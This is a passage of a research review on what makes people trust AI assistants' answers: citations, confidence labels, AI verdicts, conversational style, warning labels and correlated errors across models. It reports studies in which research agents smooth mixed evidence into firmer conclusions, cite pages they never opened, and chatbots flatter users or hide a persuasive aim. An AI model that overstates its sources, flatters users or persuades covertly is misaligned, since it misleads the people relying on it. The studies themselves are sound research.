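*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of that last test. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a website ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Each group's answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numerals that displayed a web address when the mouse was held over them. Some people saw addresses relevant to the answer, and others saw addresses picked at random from those shown for earlier participants' questions.

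Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers write that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In their analysis, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation, and a random one raised it by only 0.13. With about 870 randomly cited answers, chance could easily produce an increase as small as 0.13. The one direct comparison of random citations with none included only random citations that people had checked, and it found no significant difference.

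The lower rating for random citations is puzzling because they looked identical to relevant ones until someone moved the mouse over them, which people did for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). For those checks alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have had to lower the answer's rating by about 2.7 points. But answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below cited answers in general. Differences between the people in each group probably caused most of the 0.27-point gap, and could have affected the other comparisons too.

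Answers that people checked got lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, though seeing the address may also have lowered their trust. Surprisingly, people who had checked a random citation didn't trust later answers any less.

Even the relevant links came from the researchers, who searched Google for the text of each answer after ChatGPT had written it. A reader who followed one would have learned whether some page agreed with ChatGPT, but not where ChatGPT got the claim.

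*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence on false links, from a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links raised trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting text to show how confident the model was made people less willing to trust and share an answer, whether the confidence shown was high or low. If the highlighting had helped people check, it would have raised trust in the confident parts.

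### Source icons and confidence labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested source and confidence signals on 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with source icons, one of several displays of high or low confidence, both sources and confidence wording, or no signal.

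People were poor at spotting errors. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, although the wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw a confidence signal, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low averaged 3.62. The researchers had assigned these signals regardless of whether the answer was right, yet the signals affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers, so the signals didn't help people tell them apart.

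Source icons and simple confidence labels produced the most initial trust, and percentages produced the least. But the differences were small, and ratings were often no different from those for answers with no signal.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the signals made no detectable difference to trust, while participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones by almost two standard deviations. This is expected, since people who know the truth don't need a signal to judge an answer. With contested facts, users rarely find out whether an answer was right, so the signals' effects before that point matter more. Even so, developers have a reason not to overstate confidence, because trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had come with a high-confidence signal.

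Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment shows how icons affect people who don't check sources. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI system, though they still relied on it too much at times. Citations can therefore help, provided people open them and the pages support the answer.

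### How often the page supports the claim

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. That test is now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have moved on to checking individual claims in ordinary answers.

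Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and gave 1,000 prompts to models from the same companies. They split answers that used web search into single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the web pages. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the model's judgement 93% of the time.

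Invented links made up only 1–2% of citations. Missing support was a much bigger problem. The citation directly after a claim supported it for 30–46% of all claims, counting those without a citation. Another link elsewhere in the answer supported many of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims matched a page that the assistant's search had returned but the answer never cited. For at least 15–20% of claims, the researchers found no support in any of the pages.

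Claims without a supporting page can still be true, but they were less accurate on average. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Claims that matched uncited pages scored nearly as high, at 3.33, but readers had no way of knowing which sources they were relying on.

Amani and colleagues also found that assistants tend to cite websites that rank higher than their search results overall. They call these sites more authoritative, but the ranking they used measures popularity, which is a poor guide to a site's authority on a particular subject.

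Other tests give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on a 2025 benchmark, the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark built from real Perplexity tasks, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the lower score doesn't show that citations got worse.

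Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results, became more accurate but harder to check between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the same test on both versions, using 4,326 searches with known answers. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

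### When the answer is firmer than its sources

A cited page can support a weaker claim than the one an answer makes. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use the term *smoothing* for when a system turns mixed evidence into a more decisive conclusion than its sources allow. They tested seven systems that write long reports with citations.

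For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic" agent searched the same documents for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. The researchers then grouped the evidence by the part of the conclusion it concerned, so that a finding about cost, for example, wouldn't count against a claim about performance. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

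A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. An agent told to look for qualifications will usually find some, so the differences between systems are probably more informative than the percentages.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The researchers found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing, but Luna was already among the systems that smoothed least. Gemini cited far more documents than Luna or Sol and smoothed the most, so a long list of links doesn't mean the conclusion is careful.

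### How often people open the links

People say they check AI answers more than they seem to. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* reports a consumer survey in which 50% of daily users of AI search said they clicked through to a cited source, compared with 28% of people who used it weekly or a few times a month and 14% of those who used it less.

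Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* describes a usability study in which 19% of people searching on phones and 7.4% of those on computers clicked a citation. Half the participants scrolled through no more than 30% of the overview, so many would have missed a source or warning near the end.

Website traffic suggests a similar rate. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, pages cited in an AI Overview were clicked in about 2.1% of the searches where they appeared. If an overview cited five pages and each was clicked at that rate, at most about one search in ten led to a click on any of them.

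These figures suggest that most of the time, most readers get no use from the links on an answer. Not every answer needs checking, though, and someone who asks when a shop closes loses little by trusting the answer.

Effort is one reason people don't check citations. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click a link, but probably not if she was in a rush. Another took the presence of links as a sign that the AI had done research, which shows how links can reassure people without being opened. Interviewees liked designs that showed the relevant excerpt from the source beside the answer. This makes a claim much easier to locate, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence shown this way. But the assistant still chooses the excerpt and can leave out a qualification.

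### Is aspartame a cancer risk?

On 14 July 2023, two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) published conclusions about aspartame, a sweetener used in many diet drinks. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept its acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. Anyone who saw only the two headlines might think WHO had contradicted itself.

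IARC and JECFA answered different questions, as their joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC, 2023), explains. IARC looks for hazards, meaning substances that can cause cancer in humans. It grades the strength of the evidence, not how likely anyone is to get cancer at a given level of exposure. JECFA assesses risk, the probability of a particular harm under certain conditions and levels of exposure. A substance can be a hazard and still pose little risk at the amounts people consume.

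IARC and JECFA also largely agreed about the evidence. IARC found limited evidence linking aspartame to one type of liver cancer in humans and put it in Group 2B, the third highest of its four levels. It generally uses that group when the human evidence is "limited, but not convincing", or when only the animal evidence is convincing. JECFA concluded that the evidence of an association in humans was "not convincing". Officials from both called for better studies.

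For an adult weighing 70 kg, the limit works out as:

40 mg/kg × 70 kg = 2,800 mg a day

A can of diet drink contains about 200 or 300 mg of aspartame. Someone with a limit of 2,800 mg a day would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed it, assuming no aspartame from other food. Three cans contain 600 to 900 mg, between a fifth and a third of that limit. For a person weighing 50 kg, the limit is 2,000 mg, or about 7 to 10 cans.

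The press release on aspartame supports the claim "IARC classed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic" but not "diet drinks cause cancer". It only partly supports "WHO has confirmed that aspartame is safe", because that claim leaves out the intake limit and the call for more research. The release comes from the bodies that did the reviews, so it is reliable on what they concluded, but a reader who wants to judge the evidence needs the reviews themselves.

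IARC and WHO both posted *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) on their official websites, so linking to both copies would give the reader only one source.

### Three answers about aspartame

An assistant that defers to institutions might reply:

> Aspartame is safe at normal amounts. The joint WHO and FAO committee on food additives considers it safe up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, which is about 9 to 14 cans of diet drink for a 70 kg adult.

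One that reports who says what might reply:

In July 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, citing limited evidence. On the same day, a joint WHO and FAO committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. The agency looks at whether a substance can cause cancer, and the committee looks at how likely harm is at a given intake.

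One that weighs the evidence and gives a verdict might reply:

> Aspartame probably doesn't cause cancer in the amounts most people drink. Some evidence links it to one type of liver cancer, but that evidence is too weak to show that aspartame is the cause, and better studies could change this. Both international bodies that reviewed aspartame in 2023 found the human evidence weak.

| Answer | Source | Agreement | Uncertainty |
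|---|---|---|---|
| Defers | Names one committee | Doesn't mention IARC | Gives a limit but no doubts about the evidence |
| Reports | Names both bodies and gives the date | Explains that they answered different questions | Mentions "limited evidence" but not what it means for the reader |
| Gives a verdict | Refers to two bodies without naming them | Says that both found the evidence weak | Says how sure the assistant is and what could change its mind |

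The deferring answer is the quickest to use, but someone who has read that aspartame is "possibly carcinogenic" may suspect the assistant of hiding something. The answer also depends on the assistant choosing the right body. An assistant that deferred only to IARC, the obvious authority on cancer, would have answered "possibly", from which someone deciding whether to have a diet drink would learn very little about their risk.

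Without its last sentence, the reporting answer would make the two findings look like a dispute between experts, and the reader would have to guess which body to believe. Most readers could probably work out from that sentence that drinking an occasional can isn't much to worry about, but the assistant doesn't tell them so.

The verdict answers the question most directly and is the only one that shows how sure the assistant is. It is also the hardest to check, because "probably not" is the assistant's own judgement, so there is no source to link to for it. One more sentence naming both bodies and giving the limit in cans would fix much of this.

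### Wording an attribution

"According to WHO" is too vague here because an assistant could put it in front of either conclusion. An attribution should name the part of an organisation that did the work, especially when another part has answered a similar question.

The verb in a citation also matters. "IARC classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic" describes what the agency did. "IARC warned that aspartame may cause cancer" implies that the agency told people to avoid it, and "IARC claims" casts doubt on the conclusion. "IARC found that" endorses the conclusion while appearing only to report it. An assistant should endorse a claim openly or else use a verb that fits what the source did, such as "classified", "estimated" or "recommended".

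An attribution should keep the source's own degree of certainty, and include the date if later research could change the conclusion. "IARC classified aspartame in 2023 as possibly carcinogenic, on limited evidence" does both. Dropping "limited evidence" would smooth over some of the uncertainty, and with the date, a user who asks in 2030 will know to look for something newer.

The assistant should be clear about what it has read. If it has seen only the press release, it should write "according to a press release on the two reviews", with a link to the release, rather than "two reviews found". If it has seen only a search engine's summary of a page, it should open the page before citing it. Otherwise it would be presenting the page as support for the claim without having read it.

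## Whether a model's endorsement works as a credibility cue

When an assistant tells a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, she may believe the claim because of the studies it describes or the medical societies it names, and also because the assistant said so. If the assistant's saying so strengthens her belief at all, its endorsement is a credibility cue, as Oppenheimer's name was for the Yale students.

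To measure whether a model's endorsement adds credibility, researchers would have to hold the arguments and sources constant, including the links, since links can raise trust even when nobody opens them. Suppose three groups read the same account of the research on vaccines and autism. The first reads only that, the second also sees "There is no link" as ChatGPT's verdict, and the third sees the same sentence credited to a doctor. If the ChatGPT group believes the claim more than the group with no verdict, the endorsement has made the claim more credible. If it also believes the claim more than the doctor's group does, ChatGPT's name is the stronger cue. The researchers would also need to test false verdicts, to see whether the endorsement, like some citations, reassures people whether or not the claim is true.

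No published experiment appears to do all of this, but several do part of it.

### A verdict without reasons

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an assistant gives no reasons. In one of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them. Some students discussed each question with a language model. Others saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" naming one answer as correct. The last of the five was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always supported the wrong answer to it.

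The bare message won over 17% of students, when the researchers expected about 2.8% to end up agreeing by chance. Conversations won over 42%. Measured from the chance level, the message had a little over a third of the effect of a conversation full of arguments:

(17 − 2.8) / (42 − 2.8) ≈ 0.36

This is good evidence that an assistant's word alone can change people's answers. It doesn't show that the students were responding to AI in particular, because the instructions called the message a hint, and students might have followed a hint from anyone.

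Students who never learned the right answers followed the message almost as often after four incorrect hints from the assistant (16%) as after four correct ones (19%). Among students who saw the right answer after each question, the figures were 6% and 25%. Users rarely get such feedback on contested facts, so an assistant can keep its influence over them even if its earlier answers were wrong.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues didn't tell people whether their advisor was a language model or a person. People agreed with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. Some people may have guessed which kind of advisor they had, but much of the difference must have come from what the model wrote rather than from its name.

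### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) asked 1,000 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how accurate 21 political headlines were and how likely they would be to share them. One group saw the headlines with no credibility signal. A second saw ratings of political bias from Ground News, a news comparison service, and a third saw those ratings reversed. The fourth saw whether ChatGPT had rated each headline "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate".

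Accuracy ratings from liberals, moderates and conservatives all followed ChatGPT's labels closely, although liberals reacted most strongly when ChatGPT labeled a headline inaccurate. Responses to Ground News depended much more on politics. Its ratings raised a headline's perceived accuracy most when the headline suited the reader's side, and they had less effect on conservatives than on the other groups.

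The paper's title overstates its results. Ground News raised the average accuracy rating more than ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT came first only for willingness to share. That average is a poor test of ChatGPT's verdicts, though, because good verdicts should raise belief in some headlines and lower it in others. A bias rating is also a weak stand-in for an institution, because it indicates which way the coverage leans, not whether the story is true. The experiment therefore can't show that people would follow ChatGPT over the CDC or a professional fact-checker.

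Hoq and colleagues also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdicts reversed. Readers may have found the headlines it called inaccurate less believable even without the labels, so some of the labels' apparent effect could come from the headlines themselves.

### The same warning from AI and from fact-checkers

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the source's name. Horne showed 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users eight posts each, half of them false. Depending on the user's group, the false posts carried either no warning or a warning credited to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform.

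All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts, and the warning from the AI tool lowered it most, by a modest margin. That advantage came from people who distrusted news organisations. Among people who trusted them, the AI warning did no better than the others. Every warning was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed a mistaken one. Horne ran the experiment in May 2023, when most people had far less experience of chatbots than they do now.

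A later experiment found something similar among Republicans. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed them invented social media posts endorsing real statements by President Trump. Labels credited to AI reduced engagement with the false posts more than labels credited to independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. But fact-checking labels as a whole lowered engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

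AI seems to have an advantage mainly with people who don't trust the human alternatives, and it may lose that advantage as individual assistants acquire political reputations. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones have in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they could see that a check came from Grok, perhaps because a chatbot owned by Elon Musk seems less neutral than an unnamed "AI tool". Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

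People also follow AI fact-checks that are wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check headlines with chatbots that drew on left-leaning or right-leaning news sites. The chatbots changed people's trust in the headlines even when the chatbot and the person leaned in opposite political directions, and even when the chatbot's verdict was mistaken or inconclusive. The chatbots also gave explanations and links, so it isn't clear how much the verdict contributed.

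An earlier experiment shows how this can cancel out the benefit of a fairly accurate checker. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, although human-written fact-checks did. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

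### AI as author and AI as judge

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with people trusting something less when it carries an AI label. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. Everyone rated comments from the same pool, but some people were told that a human had written them and others that an AI had.

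People rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when labeled as human-written and 2.53 when labeled as AI-written. They also trusted the supposed human commenter more (3.69 versus 2.93). Sound comments got similar ratings under either label.

However, fallacious comments with no label averaged 2.40, slightly below those labelled as AI. So the human label and the "written by human with AI assistance" label made people more lenient, while the AI label didn't make them stricter. People who saw either of those first two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that readers use a reassuring label to save effort.

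Better evidence that an AI label can lower trust comes from Britain. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income. When a note at the end said that ChatGPT had generated it, people rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale. The note had no detectable effect on their support for the policy. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, people react this way because they assume that no human was involved.

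These results are compatible with Horne's because the labels give readers different information. "ChatGPT wrote this" identifies the author, while "ChatGPT checked this and found it accurate" is a verdict on whether the text is true. A reader can believe both that AI is right about 70% of the time when it checks a headline and that it is a slightly less careful writer than a journalist. If she starts out 50% confident in a headline, an "accurate" label raises her confidence to 70%, but learning only that AI wrote it might lower her confidence to 45%.

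Readers may also want an author to be careful and know the subject, but a judge to be neutral. That would explain why AI's warnings worked best on people who thought the news media were biased.

An assistant that answers a parent's question is both author and judge, so neither set of experiments quite fits. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case. People who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot introduced as either an AI or a human. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a human.

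The people in this experiment also considered the supposed human more neutral, which counts against the idea that AI generally benefits from seeming impartial. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group, although those excluded were similar to the rest in age, education and initial beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories in general, that the chatbot was about equally persuasive under either label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake, and that opinions of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment.

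*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants, which found no general advantage for AI over human communicators. Their effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour were similar, but AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

### A conversational manner

An assistant's manner can make a claim more believable without adding any evidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. Each person chose a sample question and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People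 found the answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of making people more careful. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some and required for others. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, but they may already have had doubts, so a button would probably do less for everyone else.

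Style also affects how people judge advice when the facts and reasoning stay the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote each piece of advice in the style of an AI (neutral and analytical), a financial planner and an online forum. When the advice had no label, their 285 participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, including how far they would trust the advice. Labelling the AI-style advice as an expert's raised ratings of its overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label, though this comparison was exploratory. An assistant that learned to write like a financial planner could gain some of a planner's credibility without giving better advice.

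Two assistants could therefore give a parent the same answer on a contested fact, for the same reasons, and still persuade her to different degrees. Training on users' ratings could reward the more persuasive manner, just as it can reward citing famous names.

### Whether warnings make people discount an assistant

A warning about an assistant is a discounting cue only if it lowers belief in what the assistant says. The most common warning tells people that they are talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this.

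Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label just before the rule took effect. They measured 1,500 British adults' support for a policy on a 100-point scale before and after they talked to a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no information, and the result doesn't show whether being an AI made the chatbot more or less persuasive.

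A third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the requirement to hide its aim of persuading them. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. This discounting cue removed about half of the effect.

Casting doubt on an assistant's neutrality also makes it somewhat less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. These people also wrote more and argued with ChatGPT more.

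Even after a warning gave people a reason to think ChatGPT was against them, its arguments kept nearly three-quarters of their effect. The drop gives a rough idea of how much people's trust in the assistant contributes, but it isn't a clean measure of endorsement because the warning may also have changed how people judged the arguments. Everyone in the experiment also held a view that most academic economists reject, so the warning made ChatGPT less useful to them.

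A warning can also lower people's opinion of an assistant without clearly reducing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner that included the words "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Another version added that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

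Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. But the researchers had decided beforehand that a reduction of 0.15 would matter, and the results don't rule out one that large. The title therefore slightly overstates the evidence that the warnings had no effect on influence.

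Flattery may be harder to discount than an argument for a policy because people already want to believe it. A parent who is convinced that a vaccine harmed her child, and whose assistant agrees, is in much the same position as the people in that experiment. A banner might lower her opinion of the assistant without changing her belief.

The warnings that worked best gave people a specific reason to doubt the chatbot they were about to talk to. A line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to have much effect, since most users already know this and it applies equally to every claim. A note that a claim about magnesium comes from a company that sells it would give users a more specific reason for doubt. In the persuasion experiments, people gave their opinions right after the conversation, so it isn't known whether even the specific warnings would still have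 an effect a month later.

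## Whether a few assistants come to shape what many people believe

When one newspaper gets a fact wrong, its rivals may correct it. Some researchers worry that AI assistants could weaken this protection, because so many people put their questions to so few systems. For that to happen, several things would have to be true:

- many people use a small number of systems;
- those systems make the same mistakes;
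- users adopt what the systems tell them;
- the effect on their beliefs lasts;
- other sources weaken, or start copying the models.

Each condition limits the harm when an assistant is wrong. If assistants made different mistakes, for example, a parent misled by one might hear the right answer from a friend who uses another.

### How many people use how few systems

In June 2026, ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Together they held 84.4% of the market, and every other assistant had less than 5%. The 84.4% fits the user counts if Sensor Tower measured the market by adding up every assistant's users, which would total about 2.4 billion, so someone who uses two assistants probably counts twice.

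The market is becoming less dependent on one company. ChatGPT's share recently fell below 50% for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). But the whole market has grown quickly. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*).

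Most of this use has nothing to do with public disputes. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Many people do ask chatbots about health, though.

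ChatGPT's loss of market share would be reassuring if Gemini and Claude made different mistakes.

### Three models that count for about 1.2

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether a few assistants come to shape what many people believe. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

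The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. GPT-4o and Claude had the highest correlation, at 0.82, and Claude and Gemini the lowest, at 0.74. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

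A standard formula converts a correlation into an effective number of independent sources. For *n* equally accurate sources whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For Spiro's three models:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2

Averaging the three forecasts therefore removes about as much error as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share, so adding more models soon stops helping.

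| Number of sources | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The 0.2 column is roughly where human forecasters belong. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between their errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' mistakes are. If two people sensibly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and it lands tails, both forecasts are 50 points too high, although neither person made a mistake. Any two forecasters share some error of this kind. Spiro didn't calculate the same figure for individual humans on the same questions.

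*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) addresses much of this problem. Kohli gave nine models from seven families tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06, so question difficulty explains little of the original correlation. Using the same formula for models and humans, Kohli found that the nine models counted for about 2.2 effective votes, while nine humans counted for four to six.

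Other studies find that models often share wrong answers as well as weak spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the figure at 87% for questions about Colombian law. For 98.4% of those questions, at least one of the 15 models tested was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

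Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Spiro suggests that the causes include overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar designs.

### Asking a second chatbot

Suppose a user asks two assistants the same yes-or-no question, on a subject where each is right 80% of the time, and they give the same answer. That answer has a 94% chance of being right if the assistants' errors are independent. The chance is 87% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39, and only 82% if the correlation is 0.77.

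When the correlation between their errors is 0.77, two assistants agree about 92% of the time: both are right in about 76% of cases and both are wrong in about 16%. Models in real panels also share errors. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent models would almost never have been wrong together.

Disagreement between assistants is more useful than agreement. If two assistants contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the user has good reason to open the sources. Some pairs may be fairly independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. But Claude and Gemini reached 0.74 on Spiro's forecasting questions, so a pair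 that differs on one subject may not differ on another. A user who wants to check an answer would usually do better to ask a pharmacist or read the review it cites than to ask a second assistant.

### Looking for the models' errors in human forecasts

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the community's forecast on each question just before that November with its forecast after 1 February 2023.

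The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but those answers also leaned towards the truth, and people were learning more about each question over time. After allowing for movement towards the actual outcome, Spiro found that the community moved only 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points that had separated them. This was too little to distinguish from no movement, as the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.27 and 0.73 points.

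This is weak evidence that no transfer took place. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. It compared people in early 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, with models that came out later. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy these models, because their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161).

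Models may make errors similar to people's because they learned them from people. Spiro compared the average human bias on five subjects with the models' average bias. Before ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both humans and models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 points. ChatGPT can't have caused that similarity, so Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people were adopting the models' biases.

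With only five subjects, neither correlation is reliable, and the change between them could be chance. The technology figure before the launch comes from 16 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have made humans and models look biased in the same direction. If Spiro is right, though, an assistant is more likely to confirm people's existing errors than to give them strange new ones. Someone who wrongly thinks magnesium cures insomnia might once have heard doubts from a friend, but an assistant trained on the same popular articles she read may agree with her.

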